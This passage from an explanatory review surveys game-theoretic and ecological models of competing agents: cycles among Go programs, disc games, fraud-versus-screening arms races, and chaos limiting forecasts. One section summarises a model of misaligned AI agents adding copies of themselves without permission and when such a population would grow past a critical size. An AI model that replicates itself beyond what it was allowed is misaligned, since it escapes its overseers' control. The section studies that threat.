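The paper contains a real cycle among three Go programs. A variant of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is ahead, beat a variant with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy variant beat a rival program called Zen every time. Yet Zen beat the value variant in 60% of games. The ratings come to 0.10 for the policy variant, 0.03 for the value variant and −0.13 for Zen, and the margins split as follows:

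| Contest | Margin | Transitive component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Policy variant against Zen | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Zen against value variant | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.27 |

The cyclic component is the same in all three contests and accounts for 71% of the sum of the squared margins. A single ranking therefore describes these programs poorly. Elo, the standard rating system in chess, predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three contests. When Balduzzi and colleagues added a cyclic term to Elo, it predicted the right favourite in all three, with win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%.

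Ratings can be even more misleading as forecasts of which programs will be common. If these programs spread according to the replicator equation, with the margins as payoffs, their shares would circle a mix in which each program's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. On average, the value variant would have a 62.5% share, Zen 25% and the policy variant 12.5%. The policy variant would be the rarest despite having the highest rating, because that rating comes from beating Zen by a large margin, while most of its opponents would be value variants, which usually beat it.

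Ratings also change when the population does. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that adding copies of an agent inflates the Elo ratings of those that beat it. In the example, a second copy of Zen doubles the policy variant's rating to 0.20, although the variant plays no better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to preferences between the outputs of language models, proves that the split is unique once the weight of each competitor is fixed. An evolving population keeps changing those weights, so a split calculated at one time may not hold later.

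*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extends the result from tables to agents with continuously varying parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. It shows that every symmetric zero-sum game, in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic game. This explains a common failure of self-play, which trains each new agent to beat the previous one. In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier agents, but in a cyclic game it may lose to its predecessor's predecessor. Training can therefore cycle without overall improvement even though each new agent beats the previous one.

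Missing contests can hide a cycle. Someone who had seen only the first two pairings of the Go programs would have ranked the value variant above the policy variant and the policy variant above Zen. Small samples can also make a cycle appear where none exists. If three equally good agents play each other once, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. A population should therefore be called cyclic only if cycles occur more often than they would by chance.

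### Disc games

Balduzzi and colleagues' 2019 paper also describes the disc game, a simple cyclic game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent v's advantage over agent w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. This equals the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w, so an agent beats any other that is less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three agents spaced evenly around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

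A population of such points cycles if the points surround the centre. Some mix of them then gives every agent a payoff of zero, and the shares keep moving around that mix. If all the points lie on one side of a straight line through the centre, the one furthest clockwise beats all the others and takes over. A pure ranking is a special case in which the points lie on a line that does not pass through the centre. With coordinates (rating, 1), for example, the formula for the advantage reduces to the difference in ratings.

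Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, show how to write essentially any symmetric zero-sum contest between pairs as a sum of disc games, either exactly or to any desired accuracy. The replicator equation then becomes a set of coupled oscillators. If the population has an equilibrium containing all its strategies, the oscillators repeatedly return arbitrarily close to their starting position. Otherwise, at least one strategy dies out, and the survivors keep cycling if several are left.

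Endless cycling is therefore normal in zero-sum contests under the replicator equation, unless one strategy beats all the others. A contest that takes several disc games to describe has several oscillators, so it may not have a single period. Its motion can be chaotic, but its long-run averages are still predictable. These results hold when the population changes gradually. If it changes in discrete steps, it moves away from the equilibrium, as Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note and as in the rock-paper-scissors example above.

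### Why similar competitors tend towards a ranking

Many real competitions produce a fairly clear ranking, even though cycling is common in theory. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) offers an explanation, which is that selection often makes competitors more alike, and contests between similar competitors are mostly transitive.

In this model, each agent has a list of traits, and f(x, y) is the advantage of an agent with traits x over one with traits y. The most important quantity is the self-play gradient, which is the rate at which an agent gains an advantage over its own copies as each of its traits changes slightly. If the gradient isn't zero, small changes in some direction help an agent. In a population whose traits differ by a small amount κ, agents further in that direction beat the others by margins of order κ, which produces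 a ranking. The cyclic component depends on products of one agent's traits with another's, so it is of order κ². As the population becomes more concentrated, the cyclic component therefore shrinks much faster than the margins that produce the ranking.

At an interior equilibrium, no small change helps, so the gradient is zero. Differences in rating are then also of order κ², so the cyclic component can remain just as important however similar the agents become. Sustaining cycles in this way takes at least two traits, because with a single trait the cyclic term of order κ² is always zero. At a boundary equilibrium, the best value of a trait is at its limit, such as always defecting. The gradient usually still points towards the limit, so a ranking forms.

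Two examples show the difference. Suppose that agents have two independent, normally distributed traits, both centred on zero, and that the cyclic part of f is x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, as in the disc game. In the first case, ratings rise steadily with the first trait, so the transitive part is x₁ − y₁. In the second, ratings peak at zero and fall by half the squared distance from it. The table gives the cyclic component's share of the average squared advantage in a large population:

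| Standard deviation of each trait | Ratings rise steadily | Ratings peak at the population's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 50% |

Cebra and Strang prove that, when the gradient is not zero, the probability that all contests fit a single ranking approaches 1 as the population concentrates. They assume that f is bounded and smooth, that agents' traits are independent draws from the same distribution, and that traits don't affect which agents meet. They then add selection, modeled by the replicator equation, and random mutation. If f is quadratic, the population settles around an interior equilibrium, with a spread that grows with the amount of mutation. The cyclic share there depends only on the shape of f and on how mutation is divided among the traits, not on the total amount of mutation.

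The simulations broadly agree with the theory. Agents inherited their parent's traits with a small random change, and selection favoured those that did better against a random sample of the population. In three of the experiments an agent's only trait was how likely it was to choose the first of two actions in a well-known game:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, in which defecting always pays more, has its equilibrium at the boundary. The population reached it in fewer than ten generations, and the cyclic share fell to zero.
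- **In the stag hunt**, which rewards coordination, the cyclic share fell to about 1% after about a hundred generations.
- **In chicken**, where a collision is disastrous for both sides, the share first rose and then fell to about 10% after nearly 250 generations.

Chicken also violates the assumptions, because its advantage function has a sharp cusp where the smooth approximation breaks down. With ten times as much random change between parent and child, the cyclic share stayed at around 40%. In further simulations with four traits and random advantage functions, the share fell to about 6% even when the population started perfectly cyclic. Of all the changes Cebra and Strang tried, only more random change between parent and child prevented a ranking from forming.

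For AI agents, the result is most plausible when an operator makes small edits to copies of one successful agent. It's much less plausible when a small edit can change an agent's behaviour completely, or when several unrelated designs compete. Cebra and Strang say their mechanism cannot explain hierarchy in diverse populations or when payoffs are rough. A new type of competitor can reveal cycles that the old population lacked. In their example, people long considered Go highly transitive, until researchers trained programs that beat superhuman Go AIs but lose to human amateurs.

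A clear ranking among similar agents may matter little in practice, because the margins between agents also shrink as they become more alike. If the advantages in the table are log odds, the better agent in a typical pair wins only about 53.5% of contests when the standard deviation is 0.1. Distinguishing this from a coin toss with reasonable confidence would take about 800 contests between the two.

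### Cycles at different levels of skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, claim that cycles are most common among players of middling skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and the top is narrow because strong players have few weaknesses to exploit. In between, many styles of play are about equally good on average but beat one another in cycles.

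The argument includes a proof that long cycles exist. If each player can transmit n bits of information through its moves before the game is decided, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down). The strategies in the proof use their opening moves to announce an identification number, then look up which of them is supposed to win and play to produce that result. Players can transmit 5.58 bits in tic-tac-toe, enough for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies, and at least 1,000 bits in Go. But nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so the proof does not show how often cycles arise among serious competitors.

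The researchers therefore also ran experiments, creating about 1,000 agents for most games by varying how far a search algorithm looks ahead and including some agents that try to lose. To measure cycling, they found the equilibrium mix of all agents in a game, put the agents in that mix into a top group, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group indicates many styles of play at a similar skill level. In all the real games they studied, including Connect Four and StarCraft II, the largest groups were at middle skill levels.

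Two games designed by theorists, the disc game and Blotto, were exceptions that did not have the shape of a spinning top. In Blotto, players divide limited resources between several contests. The groups keep growing as skill increases, because better play requires mixing more strategies. Dividing a budget between auctions or customers resembles Blotto more than chess, so we might expect cycling to increase as AI agents in such markets improve.

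The sample of agents could also have affected the result, since Czarnecki and colleagues could not guarantee that it covered all strategies evenly. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, addressed part of this concern by using more than a billion games between people. Cycling again peaked in the middle of the range, at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are found. They suggest that cycles make it hard for players to progress beyond this level, which is possible, but the overlap alone does not establish the cause. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among strategies that won between 40% and 60% of the time.

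If the pattern holds, a population that starts out weak and keeps improving at a fixed game should cycle more at first and less later. Cycling also depends on population size. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated training in which each new agent had to beat the current population on average and replaced its oldest member. Small populations cycled in nearly all the games. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training in the real games almost always reached the best strategies, but in the disc game populations of every size kept cycling. An operator who keeps only the latest few agents may therefore see cycles that a larger archive would have prevented.

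### Cycles between families of agents

Cycles can also arise between groups that do different jobs. *Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) adapts economic growth theory to a system in which a central program, the orchestrator, creates and removes agents. The agents belong to families such as perception, reasoning and generation, which share processors and memory. A family grows when another member would add more value than the resources it would use are worth, and shrinks when it would add less. Each family's output depends on its own size and on the sizes of the other families, which can raise or lower it.

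Garnier proves that at least one equilibrium exists and gives conditions under which it is stable. If families affect each other only weakly and extra members bring diminishing returns, total welfare never falls, so the population converges and cannot cycle. If families strongly support each other and one has increasing returns, several equilibria can exist, and the families' starting sizes determine which one the population reaches. If strengthening one family's influence on another makes an equilibrium unstable through a Hopf bifurcation, the family sizes start to oscillate. In a numerical example with three families, reasoning agents help perception agents, which hinder reasoning agents in return. Garnier reports cycles with a period of about 8.3 time units once the hindrance is strong enough.

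Garnier did not test the model on a real system and describes the paper as "purely theoretical". The numerical cycles also do not follow from the paper's equations. The examples assume that the value of output is its logarithm, so a 1% increase is worth the same at any level. The net value of another member of family j is then

V = wη/N − c,

where w is the weight that the orchestrator gives to the family's output, η measures returns to scale, N is the family's size and c is the cost per agent. The sizes of the other families have cancelled out, so each family simply approaches the size wη/c and stays there. For the perception family in the paper's baseline example this is 0.35 × 0.7 / 1 = 0.245, but Garnier reports an equilibrium size of 4.2. Cycles may be possible with a different measure of value and strongly increasing returns, but Garnier gives no worked example of that. The period of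 8.3 should therefore not be used in a forecast.

### Inequality among equals

A ranking by skill is different from an unequal distribution of holdings such as money, customers or computing power. The similar competitors above had a clear ranking but nearly equal chances of winning, so their holdings could stay almost equal for a long time. Equally skilled agents can also end up with very unequal holdings.

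Suppose that many identical agents start with the same amount of money. In every round, each agent's money grows by 10% or shrinks by 10% with equal probability, independently of the others. On average nobody gains or loses, but gains and losses multiply, so agents that have been lucky have more to gain from further luck. Popularity can build on luck in a similar way, as the Music Lab experiment showed for songs. The logarithm of an agent's money is a sum of independent steps, which after many rounds is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 times the square root of the number of rounds. This determines how unequal the population becomes:

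| Rounds | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 39% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 77% |

The inequality also lasts. About 47% of the agents in the richest tenth after 100 rounds are still there after 200, although only past luck distinguishes them from the rest. Persistence rises as the gaps widen, and about 68% of the richest tenth after 400 rounds are still there after 500. By the usual measures this population is stratified, and an observer could easily mistake its richest members for its most skilled. A better test of skill is whether agents that grew faster in the past also grow faster in the future, which they don't in this model.

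An agent's advantage can take a long time to show. An agent whose money grows 1% faster per round than an otherwise identical rival's has a 64% chance of being ahead after 25 rounds, 76% after 100 and 92% after 400. If the advantage lasts, forecasters should therefore be more confident at longer horizons that the better agent will be richer.

Inequality among equal agents keeps growing only if nothing redistributes the gains. If every agent pays 1% of its money into a common pool each round and all agents share the pool equally, the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.37 instead of rising towards 1. To forecast this level, we need to know how much luck varies from round to round and how much the rules redistribute, but not which agents will be lucky.

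## Models of arms races and of population growth

The replicator equation assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can model one strategy replacing another but not a strategy improving. A model of an arms race has to let each side's ability change. Biologists built such models to explain why species might keep evolving even when climate and terrain stay the same.

### The Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared how long species and larger groups had survived in the fossil record. The chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long a species had already existed (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). If the extinction rate λ is constant, half of the species present at the start are gone after a time of ln 2/λ. If agents disappeared at a constant rate of 10% a month, half would be gone after 6.9 months, and an agent that had lasted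 two years would be as likely to disappear in the next month as a new one.

Van Valen's explanation was that when one species improves, it makes life harder for others, which then adapt in turn, so no species becomes safer for long. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Other researchers soon questioned the fossil pattern, and a constant extinction rate would be weak evidence for the hypothesis anyway. For example, if an operator removes one of twenty agents at random, each has a 5% chance of removal whatever its age, even if no agent ever improves.

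*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) described how such mutual adaptation can escalate into an arms race. In 1984, Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith modeled whether it can go on forever. Their model tracks the number of species and their average lag. A species' lag is how far its fitness falls short of the best it could reach in its present surroundings.

In a simplified version without the number of species, each species closes a share k of its lag L per unit of time, and each unit of improvement adds β units to the lag of others. Then dL/dt = k(β − 1)L. If β is below 1, the lag shrinks and evolution comes to a standstill. With k = 0.1 and β = 0.8, the lag halves every 35 units of time. Steady evolution requires β to be exactly 1, which seems an unlikely coincidence. But a changing number of species could produce this balance, if more species mean more opponents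 and a large lag drives some species extinct. In the full model, coevolution can lead either to continual evolution, as in the Red Queen, or to a standstill.

### A model of attack and defence

Let x be the average attacking ability on one side and y the average defensive ability on the other. In the online marketplace, x could be how well fraud agents disguise fake goods and y how well screening agents detect them. The chance that an attack succeeds depends on the difference:

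p = 1 / [1 + e^−(x − y)]

An attack's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It is 50% when the sides are equal and 88% when attack is two units ahead. *Coevolution in a One Predator–Two Prey System* uses the same curve and describes it as suitable for contests such as speed against speed or weapon against armour.

Suppose that a successful attack earns the attacker 6 and costs the defender 4. A small increase in either trait changes the chance of success at the rate p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the sides are equal. If each trait changes in proportion to the net benefit of having a little more of it, then

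dx/dt = g [6p(1 − p) − c], dy/dt = h [4p(1 − p) − d]

where c and d are the costs of another unit of attack and defence. The speeds g and h depend on how quickly each side replaces its agents and how much variation it has to select from. Neither trait can fall below zero.

The traits can escalate without limit if each additional unit carries the same penalty as the last. Let c = 0.8, d = 0.4 and g = h = 1. Starting from equal ability, attack pulls ahead until 72% of attacks succeed. At that point p(1 − p) is 0.2, so attack grows by 6 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 per unit of time and defence by 4 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. Both keep rising at this pace, and the success rate stays at 72%. With the same numbers, if fewer than 28% of attacks succeed at the start, attackers fall further behind until attack drops to zero, and defence settles at 2.1. A forecaster would therefore need to know the starting point as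 well as the penalties.

Escalation has to stop if each additional unit costs more than the last. With c = 0.3x and d = 0.1y, another unit of attack is never worth more than 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which is what it costs at x = 5, so attack cannot stay above 5. By the same reasoning, defence cannot stay above 10. With g = h = 1, the traits settle at x = 2.0 and y = 4.1 from any starting point, and 12% of attacks succeed.

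The same costs produce cycles if attackers adapt much faster than defenders. The speeds do not change the traits' resting point, but it becomes unstable once g is more than about 2.4 times h. While attackers are behind, each improvement makes the next one more valuable, so fast attackers overshoot before defenders can respond. The rising costs keep both traits within bounds, so they circle the resting point forever.

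The cycle is easiest to follow when attackers adapt almost instantly. Defence rises from 3.9 to 5.2 while the success rate of attacks falls from 65% to 40%. More attack is then no longer worthwhile, and attack drops from 4.8 to 0.1, after which fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. The defenders are now maintaining protection that they rarely need, so they let it decline. When defence is back at 3.9, attack jumps to 4.5 and the cycle starts again. Someone who saw only the rising phase could easily mistake it for an endless arms race.

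Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) list similar possibilities in *Running with the Red Queen*, a review of the biological evidence. An arms race may reach a stable equilibrium, drive one side extinct, or alternate between escalation and de-escalation when extreme traits have drawbacks that limit them. They note that de-escalation is less well documented in nature.

The escalation case also assumes that a better variant always exists. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that arms races help AI agents learn because their opponents improve along with them, so the challenge is never far beyond their ability. But they expect progress from arms races alone to stagnate in two-player zero-sum games, where highly skilled play narrows to a few strategies that beat each other in a cycle, as at the upper tip of the spinning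 top described earlier. Fraud may have more room for escalation than a board game because new products and payment methods keep changing what the two sides can do.

### Which side gets ahead

Dawkins and Krebs suggested that prey should usually be ahead of predators, since a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested this "life–dinner principle" mathematically. They measured selection by how much longer an individual would live, in proportion to its present lifespan, if the capture rate p moved slightly in its favour. If each predator attacks once per unit of time and both species would otherwise die at a rate of 1, this gives

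- **for prey:** 1/(R + p), where R is the number of prey per predator;
- **for predators:** b/(bp + p²), where b measures how much failed hunts shorten a predator's life.

If half of all attacks succeed, b = 0.1, and there are equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is stronger on prey (0.67) than on predators (0.33), as the life–dinner principle predicts. If there are instead ten prey per predator, selection on prey drops to 0.095, because any one prey animal is rarely attacked, and selection is 3.5 times as strong on predators as on prey. McLean and colleagues conclude that the principle holds only when all else is equal.

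By the same reasoning, a few fraud agents would put little pressure on a million shopping agents whose owners each choose their own protection, but much more on a single company that protects all of them and bears every loss. Forecasters predicting which side will lead should therefore consider who pays for failures and who can respond to them.

McLean and colleagues also modelled running speed as a trait that could evolve without drawbacks. Predators and prey both kept getting faster, but the capture rate often settled at an intermediate value. When one side was far ahead, selection weakened on both, because a little more speed would seldom change the result of a chase. Such gaps exist in nature. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared the poison of newts with the resistance of the snakes that eat them, and found a mismatch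 in over a third of the samples.

### Exceeding an opponent or matching it

In the model above, a stronger attack always helps the attacker and a stronger defence always helps the defender, so neither side has a reason to weaken its trait except to avoid that trait's drawbacks. Brockhurst and colleagues associate escalation with contests like this, whose outcome depends on the difference between two traits.

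Other contests depend on whether the two sides' choices match. Suppose each fraud agent fakes either photos or sales histories, and each screening agent can check only one of the two. A screener catches a fraudster if it checks what the fraudster faked, so neither choice is better in itself. When most fraudsters fake photos, screeners that check photos spread. Faking histories then becomes safer and more common, so screeners that check histories spread. Fraudsters do better with the rarer method, so they keep moving away from the common one, and the screeners follow.

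If q is the share of screeners that check photos, r is the share of fraudsters that fake them, and each catch is worth 1 to the screener and costs the fraudster 1, the replicator equation gives

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2r − 1), dr/dt = −r(1 − r)(2q − 1)

The product q(1 − q)r(1 − r) stays constant, so the shares follow a closed loop, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. A cycle takes about 12.6 units of time near the centre and 14.0 if the shares swing between 20% and 80%. Neither side becomes more capable. But if 5% of agents on each side switch to a random choice per unit of time, small swings shrink by almost half per cycle. *Non-genetic inheritance and the patterns of antagonistic coevolution* likewise finds that a little switching between types can eliminate cycles, even when the two species affect each other strongly.

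When there are many traits to match, the side trying to escape doesn't have to return to its old position. Brockhurst and colleagues call this a chase. In a model from *Stochastic eco-evolutionary model of a prey-predator community* (2014), prey escape unless predators evolve fast enough relative to them. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) reports both chases and escalating arms races among digital predators and prey. A fraudster that keeps inventing new tricks might be in a chase even if its latest trick is no more sophisticated than its first.

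Competitors that sell the same service are less likely to sustain any of these patterns. Brockhurst and colleagues note that competing species tend to become more different, which weakens their competition. Two customer-service agents could likewise specialise in different customers, but a fraud detector cannot avoid fraudsters by specialising.

### The time-shift test

To find out which pattern a population follows, researchers can test agents from one date against opponents from earlier, the same and later dates. This requires an archive. Biologists can store some microbes, and *The feedback between selection and demography shapes genomic diversity during coevolution* identifies hosts that resisted viruses from every date in an experiment. For animals, researchers sometimes have to reconstruct ancestral proteins instead, as in *Ancestrally Reconstructed von Willebrand Factor Reveals Evidence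 for Trench Warfare Coevolution*. AI agents are much easier to archive if the operator keeps the model weights, prompts and tools. An agent that runs on another company's model may be lost if the company withdraws it.

The table shows the test applied to two of the examples above. The arms race is the escalation case, where attackers are tested against defenders. The cycle is the matching contest in which shares swing between 20% and 80%. There, screeners are tested against fraudsters, and the results are averaged over starting dates that span a full cycle.

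| Opponents' date | Success rate in the arms race | Success rate in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 units earlier | 99% | 41% |
| 7 units earlier | 98% | 50% |
| 3.5 units earlier | 91% | 59% |
| Same date | 72% | 50% |
| 3.5 units later | 39% | 41% |
| 7 units later | 14% | 50% |
| 10.5 units later | 4% | 59% |

In an arms race, agents do better the older their opponents are. In a cycle, the success rate rises and falls as the time between agents and their opponents grows, because old types of opponent become common again. In a chase, pursuers do best against opponents from the recent past and badly against those from the distant past, whose tricks they no longer look for.

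The archive has to cover a long enough period. A test using only opponents from 3.5 units earlier to 3.5 units later would show success falling steadily in both columns, and the cycle could be mistaken for an arms race. It also takes about 240 contests to distinguish 59% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

Contests between agents of the same date cannot replace this test, because the arms race's steady 72% would look the same if both sides had stopped improving. A steady 50% could come from a matching contest that has settled with both choices equally common, or from averaging results over a whole cycle. Even a clear time-shift result does not prove that the two sides caused each other's progress. Proving that still requires the comparison with frozen opponents.

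### When a population is large enough to grow

The models so far follow traits or shares and ignore the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published in October, ask when a population of misaligned agents that add further agents without permission would grow. They count active AI systems that can help add more, so a controller and the subagents that work for it as one system count as a single unit. If N is the number of units, then

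τ dN/dt = N [κp(N) − μ]

During each interval of length τ, the population makes one joint attempt to add units, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new units per existing unit on average, and a fraction μ of existing units is lost whether or not the attempt succeeds. The population is expected to grow if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

If every unit worked alone with a fixed chance of success, twice as many units would mean twice the additions and twice the losses. The population would then grow or shrink at any size, depending on how capable each unit was. Collaboration changes this because a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

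p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^−β

where p₀ is the success rate at a tested size N₀, and β measures how much additional units help. In their worked case, 16 units succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035, so doubling the population reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. Growth requires a success rate of 20%, which would follow, for instance, from κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1:

| Units | Chance of success | Expected additions | Expected losses |
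|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 17.6% | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 110.6 | 100.0 |

The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. Smaller populations are expected to shrink and larger ones to grow, even though the individual agents are the same. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. Under a weak Allee effect, individuals also benefit from having others around, but even a small population can grow.

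A constant κ means that the resources needed for new units never run short. A constant μ means that a large population is no easier to detect and shut down than a small one. Both assumptions favour growth. If the fraction lost in the example rose by two percentage points for every thousand units, the population would shrink at every size. With μ the same at every size, raising it from 10% to 11% roughly doubles the critical size, to about 950.

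The threshold also depends on how the units collaborate. Crawley and Tanaka find that it rises to about 1,700 if additional units partly duplicate each other's work. If a shared bottleneck limits the total work, the threshold is about 550, but when β is too low there is no threshold and every population declines. If units in large groups interfere with each other, growth may be possible only between about 760 and 2,600 units.

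The equation also describes only the average population. A population of 1,000 units grows by about 40% in the 22% of intervals when the attempt succeeds, and shrinks by 10% in the others. Its expected size rises because of a few lucky runs, but a typical population of this size shrinks. If all additions arrive at once and attempts are independent, a typical population grows only above about 1,900 units, four times the published threshold. The gap between the two thresholds would be smaller if successes were more frequent and each added fewer units.

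Crawley and Tanaka say that they do not aim "to make quantitatively precise predictions" and that the model does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. They recommend increasing populations gradually in controlled environments and measuring how success changes with size. There is still very little data for estimating β. For one software security benchmark, Crawley and Tanaka fitted values from 0.025 to 0.069, each based on results for 1, 4 and 16 agents. In the worked case, that range would put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 units, and all but the lowest estimates would require extrapolating far beyond the 16 agents tested.

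## Theoretical limits on prediction and sensitivity to assumptions

A forecaster who has the right equations for a population still never knows its present state exactly. How much this matters depends on how fast the initial error grows. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, an error in the estimated period adds the same timing error in every rotation, so data that are ten times more accurate extend the forecast tenfold. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better data help much less.

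### How chaos limits the forecast horizon

Suppose a share x of agents uses some trading strategy, and next month's share will be 4x(1 − x). The strategy spreads while it is rare and collapses when it becomes crowded. This rule, the logistic map, is a standard example of chaos. If the share is 30.0% now, it will be 45% in eight months, but if it is 30.1%, it will be 72%. A small error doubles each month on average, so we would expect an error of 0.1 percentage points to grow to 0.1 × 2⁸ = 25.6 points in eight months, close to the actual 27.

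If an error e₀ doubles every period and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast horizon is

T = log₂(E/e₀)

With E at 25 points, an initial error of 0.1 points gives a horizon of 8.0 months, and an error of 0.01 points gives 11.3 months. Reducing the initial error tenfold always adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, periods to the horizon. Extending the horizon from 8 months to 80 would require reducing the initial error by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

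Other features of the same system are easy to forecast. From almost any starting point, the share is above 90% in about 20% of months and below 10% in another 20%. We can therefore predict how often the strategy will be crowded in the long run, but not whether it will be crowded in a particular month three years from now. These frequencies depend on the rule. If the factor in the rule is 3.2 instead of 4, the share is no longer chaotic and eventually alternates between 51% and 80%.

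### How common chaos is when agents learn

In continuous time, chaos requires at least three quantities that can vary independently. A single population playing rock-paper-scissors has only two, because the shares playing any two moves determine the share playing the third. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who each adjust how often they play rock, paper and scissors. This gives four independent quantities, which is enough for chaos even in a simple game. When one player's gain is the other's loss, learning can be regular or chaotic depending on the players' initial strategies. In other versions of the game, Sato and colleagues found temporary chaos.

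*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that players in the zero-sum version keep returning close to their starting point and still earn, on average, exactly what they would in equilibrium. The paper contrasts this with a model in which agents with closely aligned interests share resources and learn in fixed-size steps. There the chaos is not recurrent, and average performance is worse than in equilibrium. Using the equilibrium to predict average performance would therefore be accurate in the zero-sum game but too optimistic in the other model.

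The players' memory also affects the dynamics. When players remember all past results equally well, their learning follows a version of the replicator equation for several populations. Sato and Crutchfield (2003) find in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* that when players gradually forget, the system can settle into a stable cycle, alternate between calm and irregular phases, or remain chaotic.

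To find out how common unstable learning is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves per player. The players increasingly favoured moves that would have paid off in the past. Learning usually settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and the players had short memories, but was usually unstable when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. In the games where learning was chaotic, payoffs alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

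Galla and Farmer can forecast the type of behaviour, but not its course, from the players' memory, how strongly they respond to past payoffs, and how closely their payoffs are related. If the behaviour is chaotic but involves only a few dimensions, an observer can still make short-term forecasts by looking for similar situations in past data. With many dimensions, they argue, no reasonable amount of data would be enough.

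These results need care when applied to populations. In the most irregular case, the probability of a move sometimes fell to 10⁻⁷² before the move became popular again. A computer can store a probability that small, but in a population of a million agents, no agent would be using a strategy that rare, and it could not return unless an agent reinvented it. A real population might therefore lose many of its strategies and settle into simpler behaviour.

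Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the conditions under which learning reliably reaches a single outcome become narrower as the number of players increases, and seem to vanish in the limit. Outside these conditions, learning is not always chaotic. When players' interests are aligned and their memories are long, it usually settles on one of many possible outcomes, so a forecaster needs to know the starting point.

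In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) studied two players who take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last move. The players eventually either stop changing their moves or repeat a cycle of moves. If payoffs are random and unrelated, the paper's formula implies that 12.5% of games with two moves per player contain a cycle. With 30 moves per player, 84% contain a cycle, and 36% have cycles and no point where both players stop changing moves. Cycles are more common when the players' interests conflict. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games contain a cycle.

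A further simulation ran six more realistic learning rules, including the replicator equation, on 1,000 random games with 20 moves. Across groups of similar games, the relative size of the cycles explained more than three quarters of the variation in how often learning failed to settle. It was much less informative about individual games, where the learning rules often led to different outcomes.

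The two studies of random games seem to disagree about how competition affects stability, since Galla and Farmer found the most stability in games that were nearly zero-sum. A likely explanation is that players who choose best replies always switch completely from one move to another, whereas players who forget quickly and respond weakly can settle on a mixture of moves. A forecaster would therefore have to know how agents learn as well as how much their interests conflict.

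Real games are also not random. Pangallo and colleagues compare their work with Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, although many real ones have lasted a long time. The designers of a marketplace may likewise choose rules that discourage cycling. The 84% is best used as a starting estimate and revised once something is known about the actual game.

Evolving traits can also be chaotic. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2014), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution*, modelled competition that depends on many traits at once and found that chaos is very common when there are many interacting traits. This is a problem for forecasts of arms races, which usually follow one trait on each side. If an attack's success depends on dozens of interacting skills, a forecaster may be able to predict that both sides will keep changing but not which skills they will improve next.

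### What is undecidable

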